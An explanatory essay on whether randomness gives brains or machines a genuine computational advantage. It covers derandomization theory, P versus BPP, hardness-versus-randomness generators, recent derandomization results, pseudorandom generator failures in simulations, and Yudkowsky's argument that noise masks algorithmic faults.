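# Whether randomness is a genuine computational resource for general intelligence

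## What it would mean for randomness to be a resource

Nerve cells are noisy and often respond differently to the same signal, whereas a digital computer that runs the same program on the same data gives the same answer every time. The question is whether this noise gives brains abilities that a machine without randomness could match only with far more computing resources, or could not match at all. This matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because some forecasters use estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when machines will reach human-level intelligence. If noise contributes something those estimates leave out, the predicted dates may be too early.

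Some researchers already treat the question as nearly settled. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025), a review, describes neural noise as "a fundamental computational resource" that helps networks represent probabilities, explore, and escape from mediocre solutions. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) lists similar uses: noise that lifts a weak signal over a detection threshold, variability that aids exploration and learning, and random firing as a basis for probabilistic inference. These may all be real uses of noise, but whether they amount to an advantage depends on what else could do the same job, and how efficiently.

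### Chance, imitation chance and chaos

In a deterministic computation, the program and its input together settle every step. A randomized computation also uses coin tosses, or their equivalent, at certain steps, so it may give different answers on different runs. Quanta Magazine's *How Randomness Improves Algorithms* (2023) illustrates the idea with a test for prime numbers. Pierre de Fermat proved that if N is prime, then x^N − x is a multiple of N for every whole number x. To test 15, the algorithm picks an x at random, say 2. Since 2^15 − 2 is 32,766, which is not a multiple of 15, 15 is not prime. Some composite numbers pass for particular choices of x (341 passes for 2 but fails for 3), so the algorithm repeats the test with new random values of x. This gives a quick answer with a small chance of error.

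"True randomness" here refers to a process whose outcomes no computation could predict, such as thermal or quantum noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse in ordinary speech: outcomes that are haphazard, outcomes that nobody can predict, and outcomes that come about by chance. The philosopher Thomas Icard adds that mathematicians can measure the disorder of a string of digits without mentioning chance, by the length of its shortest possible description. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, which is a chance outcome with a very short description.

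A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that passes for random. A toy version takes a number from 0 to 15, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it yields 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on, returning to 7 after sixteen steps. The list looks haphazard, except that even and odd numbers alternate. Serious generators have far longer seeds, and their designers aim for output in which no program with a feasible running time can find such a pattern. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a "digital computer with a random element", which has instructions for throwing a die. He remarked that an observer could not normally tell whether a machine had one, since choices that followed the digits of π would look much the same.

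Chaos also resembles chance, but it is deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chaotic behaviour as seeming random while following precise rules, with extreme sensitivity to the starting conditions. For example, if a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x), an error in the starting value doubles, on average, at every step, so an error of one part in a billion ruins the prediction after about thirty steps. Turing's physical example was that shifting an electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Restarting a chaotic rule from exactly the same number still gives exactly the same sequence. A brain could therefore be unpredictable in practice without containing any true randomness, although a chaotic brain would also amplify any thermal noise it did contain. Knowing the seed would make a pseudorandom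 generator predictable, and knowing the exact starting state would do the same for a chaotic system, but there is no missing fact that would make true randomness predictable.

### Three claims about noise

A resource is something whose removal makes a task impossible or makes it take more time, memory, data or energy. When an experimenter switches off the noise in a system that evolved or trained with it, performance often drops, but this may happen only because the system had adapted to its noise. A fair test compares the noisy system with the best noise-free system that anyone could build for the task, or with the same system running on pseudorandom numbers.

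These comparisons can support three different claims. The first is that randomness gives an algorithmic advantage, meaning that random choices, from any source, beat the best deterministic method on the same budget. For example, a pollster who calls a thousand people chosen at random will usually get within about three percentage points of the true figure, however opinion is distributed. Any fixed list of a thousand names will give a badly wrong estimate for some distribution of opinion. A pseudorandom generator can pick the names as well as quantum noise can.

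Turing made a similar case for putting a random element into a learning machine, though his example supports it poorly. He considered searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81. A systematic search from 51 upward finds it on the thirty-first try, while random guessing with repeats allowed would take about 150 tries on average. His argument works when there are many solutions but a systematic search may first have to go through a long stretch that contains none, and he thought learning was this kind of search.

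The algorithmic advantages of randomness can also be provisional, because researchers often measure them against the best deterministic method known. For decades, a standard example of such an advantage was the problem of finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins every point in a network. A randomized algorithm solved it in time proportional to the size of the network, and the best deterministic algorithm was slightly slower. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a deterministic algorithm that also runs in linear time, using main ideas that came from an AI model.

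A source advantage is a stronger kind of advantage, in which true randomness beats a pseudorandom generator on the same task. For example, if an online card room shuffles with a pseudorandom generator, a player who discovers the seed can work out every hand. A card room that shuffles with thermal noise has no seed to leak. The two rooms use the same game and shuffling method, and differ only in where their random numbers come from.

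Physical noise offers an energy advantage when using or tolerating it takes less energy than suppressing it or generating random numbers digitally. Two people talking at a loud party face a similar choice. They can shout until every word gets through, or speak normally, miss a word now and then, and fill the gaps from context. Speaking normally is less tiring and usually good enough.

The three advantages have different consequences for digital machines. An algorithmic advantage is available to any computer that can run a pseudorandom generator, so a brain would gain nothing from it that a laptop couldn't. A source advantage would put purely deterministic hardware at a disadvantage, which an engineer could remove by attaching a physical noise source. An energy advantage would change how much energy a machine uses, but not which problems it can solve. As they stand, the uses of noise in the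 two neuroscience lists above are candidates for an algorithmic advantage. Establishing a source or energy advantage would require evidence that pseudorandom numbers work worse or use more energy.

### What a coin cannot add

Randomness would be a resource in a much stronger sense than any of these if it let a machine solve problems that no deterministic machine can solve, however long it runs. *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro, 1956) showed that ordinary coin flips do not make this possible.

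Their set-up, restated in Phillips's *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, is an idealized computer with no limit on time or memory, fed by a device that prints 1 with some fixed probability p and 0 otherwise. They asked whether such a machine could list a set of symbols that no machine without the device could list. On a strict reading, the machine had to produce exactly that set with a probability above zero. On a lenient reading, each member of the set, and no other symbol, had to appear with a probability above one half. On either reading, the device does not let the machine list any new sets if p is a computable number, meaning that some program can work out its digits to any length. One half, 1/3 and 1/π are all computable.

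Ord and Kieu's *Using biased coins as oracles* gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a coin-tossing program reaches the right answer with a probability above one half. A deterministic program can simulate all its possible runs in parallel. At each coin toss, the simulation splits into a heads branch and a tails branch and divides the weight between them, equally for a fair coin and in the ratio p to 1 − p for a biased one. When a branch finishes, the simulation adds its weight to a running total for the answer that branch reached, and it stops as soon as one total passes one half. It always stops, because the total for the right answer approaches a value above one half. It never stops on a wrong answer, because the totals together never exceed one. For example, if a program tosses three coins and errs only when all three land heads, there are eight branches of weight 1/8, and the simulation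 stops once five of the seven correct branches have finished.

The argument fails for a coin whose bias is uncomputable. Ord and Kieu imagine a coin whose probability of heads, written in binary, has 1 as its nth digit if the nth computer program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. No algorithm can compute all these digits, but a machine could estimate the bias by tossing the coin often enough and then read them off. By their formula, estimating the bias to within about a millionth, with at most one chance in a thousand of error, takes 2^48 tosses, or roughly 280 trillion. Getting to within a billionth takes 2^68 tosses, which would take a device making a billion tosses a second more than nine thousand years and would show whether only about thirty programs halt.

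Someone would also have to supply a coin with the right bias. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so the exact bias of an actual bent coin, if it has one, probably is too. But that bias is accidental, so there is no reason for its digits to encode the answers to anybody's questions. Gerald Sacks made this point precise in 1963 by proving that if a machine can compute a particular sequence from random digits with any probability above zero, then the sequence was already computable without them. *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) treats the 1956 result as an early predecessor of Sacks's theorem.

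A fair coin does let a machine print an uncomputable string. If the machine prints its tosses forever, the result is uncomputable with probability 1, because there are only countably many programs and the tosses have probability 0 of matching the output of any given one. Phillips objects that this makes the theorem look like nonsense. The answer is that nobody can choose which uncomputable string the machine prints.

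Rumyantsev and Shen (2013), in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects*, prove that if a coin-tossing machine prints one particular infinite string with positive probability, a deterministic program can print that string too. Suppose the machine prints the string with probability 3/10. For a long enough initial segment of the string, the probability that the machine's output begins with that segment is below 4/10. From there, a deterministic program can extend the string digit by digit, simulating more and more coin sequences until it finds a next digit whose probability exceeds 2/10. The correct digit has probability at least 3/10, and no other digit can also exceed 2/10, because the total would then be more than 4/10. The program therefore reproduces the whole string without tossing a coin.

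Rumyantsev and Shen also describe tasks between these extremes, in which any string with a certain property will do. For example, a coin-tossing machine can, with positive probability, print an infinite string in which the gaps between successive 1s outgrow every computable function, which no deterministic machine can do because its output would be computable. However, no finite part of the string could confirm that it has this property. Rumyantsev and Shen prove that if any failure must show up after finitely many digits, and the coin-tossing machine succeeds with probability 1, then some deterministic program also succeeds. This leaves little room for coin tosses to give people an ability that deterministic machines lack, because a person says and does finitely many things in a lifetime and every finite string is computable.

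The theorem leaves open how much extra computation is needed to replace randomness. A program that tosses a hundred coins has 2^100 branches, about 10^30, and a computer that followed a billion billion of them every second would need some forty thousand years. De Leeuw and colleagues warned that their results gave no information about the relative speeds of machines on finite tasks. For many problems, theorists have found much more efficient ways to replace coin tosses than following every branch. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a full derandomization of computations that use very little memory, which replaces every randomized algorithm of that kind with a deterministic one. The open question is how much extra computation is still needed to do without randomness.

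How much computation randomness saves depends on the task. The task here is general intelligence, meaning competence across many cognitive tasks, whose arrival forecasters try to date. Turing had a similar breadth in mind when he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". A modest advantage from randomness in something brains do all day, such as making sense of an ambiguous sight or deciding what to try next, could matter a good deal to a forecast, and much more than an enormous advantage on a contrived puzzle that people never need to solve.

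## What it costs to replace random bits in an algorithm

Since the late 1970s, deciding whether two algebraic expressions are the same polynomial has been one of the main test cases for replacing random bits without much extra computation.

### Checking an identity at random points

One way to check the claim that (x + y)³ equals x³ + y³ is to multiply out the left side and compare. It takes less work to pick x and y at random from the whole numbers 0 to 29 and calculate both sides. If x is 4 and y is 7, the left side is 1,331 and the right side is 407, so the claim is false. The test misses the error only when the difference between the two sides, 3xy(x + y), is zero, which happens only if x or y is zero. That covers 59 of the 900 possible pairs, so one trial misses the error about 6.6 per cent of the time, and ten independent trials all miss it about once in 680 billion attempts. If two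 expressions are equal, the test never reports a difference.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance that two different polynomials agree at a random point, even when their difference is not known in advance. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats. If both polynomials have degree at most d, and each variable takes a random value from a set of S numbers, they agree with probability at most d/S. In the example this is 3/30, or one in ten, so the chance that ten independent trials all fail to tell the polynomials apart is at most one in ten billion.

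For one variable, the lemma follows from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For two variables, we can write the difference as a polynomial in y whose coefficients are polynomials in x. If the highest power of y is y^k, its coefficient has degree at most d − k, so it is zero at a random x with probability at most (d − k)/S. If it is not zero, the difference becomes a polynomial of degree k in y alone, and a random y is one of its roots with probability at most k/S. These two bounds add up to d/S, and the same step handles each additional variable.

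The advantage grows with the size of the expression. The product (x1 + y1)(x2 + y2)…(x50 + y50) takes 99 additions and multiplications to evaluate, but it has about a million billion terms when multiplied out. A deterministic test could instead evaluate it on a fixed set of points that is certain to expose any difference. If no variable is squared or raised to a higher power, trying every combination of 0s and 1s for the hundred variables is enough, but there are 2^100 combinations. Cleverer methods exist for special kinds of expression. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, early November 2026) reports that, for expressions in general, random evaluation takes polynomial time and the best deterministic algorithms take exponential time.

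### P and BPP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never takes more steps than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the class that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using random bits, with at least a two-thirds chance of a correct answer on every input. The probability is over the algorithm's coin tosses, so an algorithm that works on most inputs but always fails on a few does not qualify. The two-thirds threshold is a convention, because running the algorithm a hundred times and taking the majority answer cuts the error to less than one in a thousand.

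Every problem in P is also in BPP, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved whether the two classes are equal. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), John Gill, who defined BPP in the 1970s, conjectured that they differ, and evidence for his view accumulated for a while. Most computer scientists now believe, reluctantly, that P = BPP. If they are right, randomness never turns an exponential-time yes-or-no problem into a polynomial-time one, although it could still reduce the running time by a large polynomial factor.

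### Turning a hard problem into random-looking bits

The main reason for believing that P = BPP is a method for building pseudorandom generators with very short seeds. A randomized algorithm that takes T steps can use at most T random bits, because reading each one takes a step. Trying all 2^T strings of bits would take far too long. But suppose a generator could stretch a seed of 2 × log2(T) bits into T bits that serve the algorithm as well as coin tosses would. There are only T² seeds of that length, so a deterministic program can run the algorithm once for each seed and give the majority answer. An algorithm that takes a million steps would need a seed of 40 bits, so the program would try about 10^12 seeds instead of 2^1,000,000 strings.

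The majority answer over all seeds is right if the algorithm cannot distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. With real coin tosses, the algorithm is right at least 67 per cent of the time. If it were right for only half of the seeds, running it on that input would detect the generator. The generator therefore only needs to pass every test that takes about T steps, where T is the algorithm's running time.

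Theorists represent such tests as Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and measure their size by the number of gates. Circuits are convenient because a designer can build a particular input into them. Under the definition in *Hardness vs. Randomness* (de Boer, 2024), a generator with n output bits qualifies if no circuit of size n accepts its output with a probability more than 1/n away from that for truly random bits. The generator may take much longer to run than the algorithm that uses its output, but a cryptographic generator has to be quick and still withstand attackers who can use far more computing time than it does.

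Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson (1994) built generators of this kind from hard functions. Let f map a short string of bits to a single bit, and suppose that no small circuit can guess the value of f much better than chance. If x is a random string, a small circuit can barely distinguish f(x) from a fresh coin toss, even if it receives x. This gives one extra bit, and the generator produces many by applying f to overlapping pieces of the same seed.

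A toy version arranges nine seed bits in a three-by-three grid. The three rows, three columns, and six diagonals that wrap around the edges make twelve lines of three cells, and any two lines share at most one cell. Applying f to the three bits on each line turns nine bits into twelve. The full construction uses T pieces of the seed, each with a length proportional to log T. The seed is longer than a piece by only a constant factor, but any two pieces share only a small fraction of their bits.

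The proof relies on the small overlaps. Suppose a small circuit could distinguish the twelve output bits from coin tosses. Replacing the output bits with coin tosses one at a time shows that some small circuit can then predict one of the bits from the ones before it. Say it predicts the bit for the middle row. If we fix the six seed bits outside that row at the values that make the predictor most accurate, each earlier output bit depends on at most one cell of the middle row, so a table with two entries can supply it. The predictor and the tables together form a small circuit that guesses f better than chance, which contradicts the assumption that f is hard.

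Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson (1997) showed that it is enough if no small circuit computes f correctly on every input, because a construction can turn such an f into a function that small circuits cannot guess. In the version of their theorem given in *Using Hardness vs Randomness to Design Low-Space Algorithms* (Pyne and Tell, 2026), P = BPP if some problem solvable in exponential time (2^(cn) steps for some constant c) needs circuits of size 2^(0.01n) at every input length. Any positive constant would work in place of 0.01.

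The assumption is plausible because its failure would be strange. Every exponential-time problem, however contrived, would become enormously easier to solve at some input lengths if we could design a special circuit for each length. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* attributes the change of opinion on BPP to theorists finding it much easier to believe that hard exponential-time problems exist than that P and BPP differ.

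No one is close to proving the assumption. Chukhin and colleagues report that the strongest lower bound for any problem in P is about 3.5n gates. Even for a far larger class of exponential-time problems, the best bound is only slightly more than proportional to n. For inputs of 10,000 bits, 3.5n is 35,000 gates, while the assumption requires 2^100, or about 10^30. If the assumption is false, the derandomized program would still print answers, but they might be wrong.

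### How small the overhead could be

The polynomial in this theorem can be huge. To fool circuits with T gates, the function f must need at least T gates. If f needs only 2^(0.01n) gates on n-bit inputs, n must be at least 100 × log2(T). The seed must be at least n bits long, so there are at least T^100 seeds to try.

Doron, Zuckerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* that the overhead depends on how long the pseudorandom generator takes to run and how long its seed is. For a randomized algorithm that runs in time T, Doron, Moshkovitz, Oh and Zuckerman (2020) had earlier brought the total time down to roughly T². This required a much stronger assumption, that some problem solvable in 2^n steps can't be solved by circuits with nearly 2^n gates, even if the circuits can use random bits and nondeterministic guesses.

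A generator that works against every circuit of size T needs a seed of at least log2(T) bits, so there are at least T seeds, and running the algorithm on all of them takes at least T² steps. Chen and Tell (2020), in *Simple and fast derandomization from very hard functions*, noticed that derandomization doesn't need such a strong generator. The relevant circuits all come from one algorithm and differ only in the n-bit input wired into them. A generator that handles just these circuits needs a seed of only about log2(n) bits, which leaves about n seeds to try. Chen and Tell showed how to build one, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as most cryptography requires, and that some exponential-time problem cannot be solved even slightly faster by algorithms given a very large amount of advice prepared in advance. The total time is then n × T^(1+ε), where ε can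 be as small as one likes.

A counting argument shows why a number of runs proportional to n should be enough. Suppose we run the algorithm with m random strings and take the majority answer. For any one input, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−m/18). There are 2^1000 inputs of 1,000 bits, and with 12,500 strings the expected number of inputs that go wrong is below one, so some fixed list of 12,500 strings must give the right answer on every one of these inputs. The textbook chapter *Modeling randomized computation* uses this kind of reasoning to prove that circuits of polynomial size can compute everything in BPP. A machine with the right list built in would need no random bits and no unproved assumption, but finding the list is difficult, and the generator is meant to solve that problem.

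Chen and Tell also showed that, under similar assumptions, a deterministic algorithm that is allowed some mistakes can run in about n^ε × T steps, hardly more than the randomized one. It errs only on inputs that no procedure running in time T could find except with negligible probability. A machine whose inputs come from processes that run in time T would therefore almost never receive such an input.

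| Method | Deterministic time | Steps if T is 1,000,000 and n is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every branch | about 2^T | about 10^301,000 |
| Impagliazzo and Wigderson, with the constant 0.01 | at least T^100 | at least 10^600 |
| Doron, Moshkovitz, Oh and Zuckerman | about T² | about 10^12 |
| Chen and Tell, right on every input | about n × T | about 10^9 |
| Chen and Tell, with errors nobody can find | about T | about 10^6 |

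The figures leave out constant factors and the small ε in the exponents, so real programs would do worse. The theorems also cover only algorithms that can freely read their whole input. The advantages of randomness are much better established when part of the input is hidden or when an opponent chooses it.

### A lower bound that lost its assumption

Chen and Tell argued that the factor of n could not shrink any further. Their argument assumed #NSETH, a hypothesis about k-SAT, the problem of finding an assignment of true and false to n variables that satisfies a list of conditions, each an OR of at most k variables or their negations. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Under #NSETH, for every ε above zero there is some k for which no machine can count the satisfying assignments in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, even a machine that may guess, provided it gives either the correct count or no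 answer. *Superfast derandomization*, an entry in a list of open problems from August 2026, treated the factor of n as probably the best possible because of this argument.

In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time for some positive constant c. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial factor times 2^O(n × log log n / √(log n)). The algorithm decides k-SAT and counts the solutions for every fixed k. Because log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows, the exponent is below (1 − ε)n for large enough n, whatever k is. A deterministic algorithm is also a nondeterministic algorithm that makes no guesses, so #NSETH is false too.

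Chen and Tell's proof is still correct, but its premise is now known to be false, so it gives no reason to think that the factor of n is necessary. The factor might still be necessary because, as Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can be true.

The remaining assumptions call for some caution. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted two more standard hypotheses in October, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Each hypothesis concerned a particular problem, so one clever algorithm was enough to refute it. The assumption behind P = BPP requires only that some problem among those that take exponential time be hard. Chen and Tell's second assumption also requires only that some hard problem exist, and a theorem from the 1960s guarantees one if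 the faster algorithms get no advice. But this assumption allows almost no speed-up, so an overhead of about n deserves less confidence than P = BPP.

Chukhin and colleagues note that the SAT algorithm also gave the first proof that a problem in a certain large exponential-time class needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly in n. The proof relies on older theorems that turn fast SAT algorithms into lower bounds.

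### What the 2026 results removed

In June 2026, Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf removed the random bits from a parallel algorithm for bipartite matching. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a version of the problem in which n men and n women must all be paired off, given a list of who is willing to date whom. A single processor can do this deterministically in polynomial time. Polynomially many processors working in parallel can do it in time polynomial in log n, but from the 1980s until 2026 the fast general methods needed random bits.

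Deciding whether everyone can be paired off amounts to testing whether a polynomial is zero. The polynomial is the determinant of a table with a row for each man and a column for each woman. Each cell contains its own variable if the two are willing and 0 if they are not. The determinant is a sum of signed terms, one for each way of pairing everyone off. A term is zero if it includes an unwilling couple, and the other terms cannot cancel because each contains a different set of variables. The determinant is therefore the zero polynomial exactly when no complete pairing of willing couples exists, and a parallel machine can check this by evaluating it at random numbers. The new algorithm is also fast in parallel, but it uses no random bits and finds the pairing as well as deciding whether one exists.

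OpenAI's October result on memory, L = RL = BPL, is broader. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic machine can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough for a few pointers to positions in the input. BPL adds random bits and a small chance of error, and RL allows errors only when the correct answer is yes. A maze shows how randomness helps when memory is short. Suppose someone must find out whether a route connects two places in a huge maze, but can remember only where they are and how many steps they have taken. If a route exists, they will very probably reach the second place by wandering at random for long enough. In 2005 Omer Reingold found a deterministic method for this task that also needs only logarithmic memory, and the October result extends this to every problem in BPL.

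The proof was first written on paper, and OpenAI had produced a version in the proof-checking language Lean by 15 October, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, ranks the result among the great conjectures about derandomization "short of P=BPP". The memory at stake was modest, however. *Derandomize BPL in space o(log^{3/2} n / sqrt(log log n))*, an open-problem entry from August 2026, reports that deterministic machines could already manage with slightly less than (log n)^(3/2) bits of memory, ignoring constant factors. For an input of a billion symbols, that is at most about 160 bits, compared with 30 for log n. Randomness could therefore have cut memory use by a factor of about five at most.

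The deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which appeared in November, closed an even smaller gap. *Find a deterministic linear-time comparison-based MST algorithm*, from the same list of problems, gives the earlier deterministic record, which Bernard Chazelle set in 2000. His algorithm takes time proportional to the number of links multiplied by the inverse Ackermann function, which grows without limit but does not exceed 4 for any network that could physically exist. So randomness had provided a speedup of at most about a factor of four.

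The fourth result, VP ≠ VNP, is a proof that a certain polynomial, the permanent, is hard to compute. It is not a derandomization, but it matters here because generators are built from hard problems. The permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Circuits made of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of an n-by-n table with a number of gates polynomial in n. The AI company Anthropic proved in November that the permanent needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c, which is more than any polynomial, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. Aaronson reports that OpenAI released its own proof on the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

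Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo (2004) had shown how to use such a polynomial to test identities without random bits, by applying Nisan and Wigderson's method with a hard polynomial in place of the hard function. To test whether an expression in n variables, of polynomial size and degree, is zero, they take a seed of about k^4 new variables and choose n overlapping pieces of it, each with k² variables, enough to fill a k-by-k table. They replace each of the n original variables with the permanent of its own piece. If this turned a nonzero expression into zero, one could extract from the expression a circuit for the k-by-k permanent whose size is at most some fixed power of n.

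Anthropic's bound rules out such a circuit once 2^(c(log k)^(4/3)) exceeds that power of n, which happens when log k is a constant multiple of (log n)^(3/4). The new expression is then zero only if the old one was, and it has only k^4 variables. Evaluating it on a full grid of points takes time roughly exponential in k^4, or 2^(2^(C(log n)^(3/4))) steps for some constant C.

This running time grows more slowly than 2^(n^ε) for any ε above zero, so identity testing for such expressions no longer needs exponential time, but it is still far from polynomial. If n is 65,536 and C is 1, which is a generous assumption, the formula gives 2^256 steps, or about 10^77, while a random test needs a few evaluations.

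Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved a result in the opposite direction, which Chukhin and colleagues restate with later refinements. If a deterministic identity test runs in less than exponential time, then either the permanent is hard for arithmetic circuits or certain exponential-time problems are hard for Boolean circuits. Before November, finding such a test would therefore have settled one of two famous open questions, which helps explain why it was so hard to find. The hardness of the permanent is now a theorem, so this obstacle is gone.

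### From growth rates to actual sizes

All of these theorems describe how running time grows as inputs become larger without limit, whereas a brain has a particular size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the SAT algorithm's parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe contains fewer than 2^300 atoms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical SAT programs use. For the same reason, the refutation of #NSETH gives no practical way to avoid the factor of n on inputs of ordinary length.

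The factor of n comes from guaranteeing a right answer on every possible input, which brains don't do. If a brain runs a noisy process once and accepts an occasional mistake, a computer can run the same process once with one pseudorandom seed and accept the same mistakes. The extra work is generating one pseudorandom number for each random event, which takes time and energy. Trying every seed shows what a deterministic machine could do in principle, but an engineer would not imitate a brain that way. On a task with a million bits of input, the million-fold overhead would overwhelm most other uncertainties in an estimate of how much computation the brain does.

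### Pseudorandom numbers in practice

Most programs that need random numbers already use a pseudorandom generator with a single seed. *Modeling randomized computation* quotes John von Neumann's 1951 joke that anyone who tries to produce random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". In practice, the results are usually indistinguishable from those of true randomness, but there are exceptions, some of which are hard to notice.

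Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong (1992) described a famous failure of a pseudorandom generator in *Monte Carlo Simulations: Hidden Errors from "Good" Random Number Generators*. They simulated the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. The two-dimensional model has an exact solution, so they could check their results. They used the Wolff algorithm, which starts from one magnet, grows a cluster by repeatedly adding neighbours that point the same way with a fixed probability, and then flips the whole cluster. With R250, a generator that physicists considered high-quality, the simulated energy and heat capacity were wrong by many times the statistical error. A simpler generator with well-known flaws came closer to the exact values.

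R250 makes each new number by comparing the numbers 103 and 250 places earlier, bit by bit, and writing a 0 where they agree and a 1 where they differ. If both earlier numbers are in the lower half of the range, their leading bits are both 0, so the new number must be in the lower half too. Many tests of randomness look only at single numbers or pairs, so they miss a pattern that involves three numbers spread over 250 places. The Wolff algorithm uses a long run of consecutive numbers to grow one cluster, so the pattern can affect the size of the clusters. Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong advised physicists to test each generator together with the algorithm that will use it, even if the generator has passed other tests.

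The episode does not establish a source advantage. Thermal noise would have given the right physics, but it should be compared with the best pseudorandom generator, and R250 was a poor one by today's standards. A cryptographic generator can expand perhaps 256 truly random bits into more output than any simulation will use. If a simulation of a magnet or a brain gave noticeably different results with such a generator than with thermal noise, the simulation could be used to tell the generator's output from coin tosses. Cryptographers have been trying to find such a method for decades, because it would help them break the cipher on which the generator is based. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, and a proof would imply that P ≠ NP.

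## When a random choice beats every fixed rule

The physicist E. T. Jaynes regarded randomness as a substitute for thought. According to *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019), he held that for every randomized method there is a nonrandomized one that gets better results from the same data but takes more thinking. *Worse Than Random* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applied this idea to artificial intelligence, where programmers often improve an algorithm by adding noise to it.

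Yudkowsky's example is a lock that takes four numbers, each with 20 possible values, for 160,000 combinations. A program that keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it, while one that enters random combinations will take 160,000 tries on average. Random entry helps only because repeating a failed combination is pointless, and a programmer who knows this can write a program that never repeats a combination, which takes about 80,000 tries on average. Yudkowsky concluded that if noise improves an algorithm, some step in it was doing worse than random, and that whoever spots the fault can usually do better by fixing it directly.

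He suspected that noise in neural networks often hides this kind of fault. A network might see 70 blue cards and 30 red ones and then give the next card a 90 per cent chance of being blue, because it adjusts its connections too much after each card. Its programmer could mix random cards into the training data until the prediction falls to 70 per cent, but smaller adjustments would have the same effect without spoiling the data. If the cards came in a repeating pattern of seven blue and three red, the random cards might hide that pattern.

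### The averaging argument

The core of the case against randomness is a two-line proof:

1. Once we fix the random bits that a randomized algorithm uses (its seed), it becomes a deterministic algorithm, so its average score is the average of the scores of these deterministic algorithms.
2. An average cannot be higher than its highest member, so at least one fixed seed does as well as the randomized algorithm or better.

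If a program has three seeds that solve 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the problems it meets, picking one at random with equal probability solves 70 per cent on average, while always using the third solves 80 per cent. The same reasoning applies to decisions. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, explains that people who maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the outcomes, never need to toss a coin. They may toss one to choose between options they value equally, but simply taking either option would be just as good.

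The proof leaves out the work of finding the best seed. A 128-bit seed has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and ranking them would require a representative set of problems and a great deal of computing. Icard therefore thinks it is reasonable to randomize when there is no more time to think and the best option found so far is a random one.

The proof also assumes that the problems arrive with the same probabilities whichever seed the program uses. That assumption fails if somebody chooses the problems after studying the program.

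### The replies to Yudkowsky

A day later, in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), Yudkowsky addressed a textbook proof that seems to favour randomness. A program combines the yes-or-no predictions of n experts. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the program halves an expert's weight after each mistake. If the program always follows the side with more weight, it makes at most 2.41 × (m + log2(n)) mistakes, where m is the number made by the best expert. If it picks each side with a probability proportional to its weight, the expected number is at most 1.39m + 2 ln(n). With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes, the limit is about 251 for the fixed rule and 145 for the random one.

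Yudkowsky pointed out that both limits describe the worst case, as if an opponent who knew everything about the program except its random bits chose each outcome. If the opponent also knew the random bits, the second limit would no longer hold. He predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems, and a commenter who simulated independent experts found that it did.

Scott Aaronson accepted the averaging argument in the discussion below the post but offered a puzzle in which randomness provably helps. In a string of n bits, exactly a quarter are 1s, and they are all in the left half or all in the right half. The task is to find out which half. Any deterministic program may have to look at n/4 + 1 bits, because the first n/4 it looks at could all be 0s. That is 250,001 bits in a string of a million. A program that looks at random positions has a one in four chance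 of finding a 1 each time, so it needs about four looks on average.

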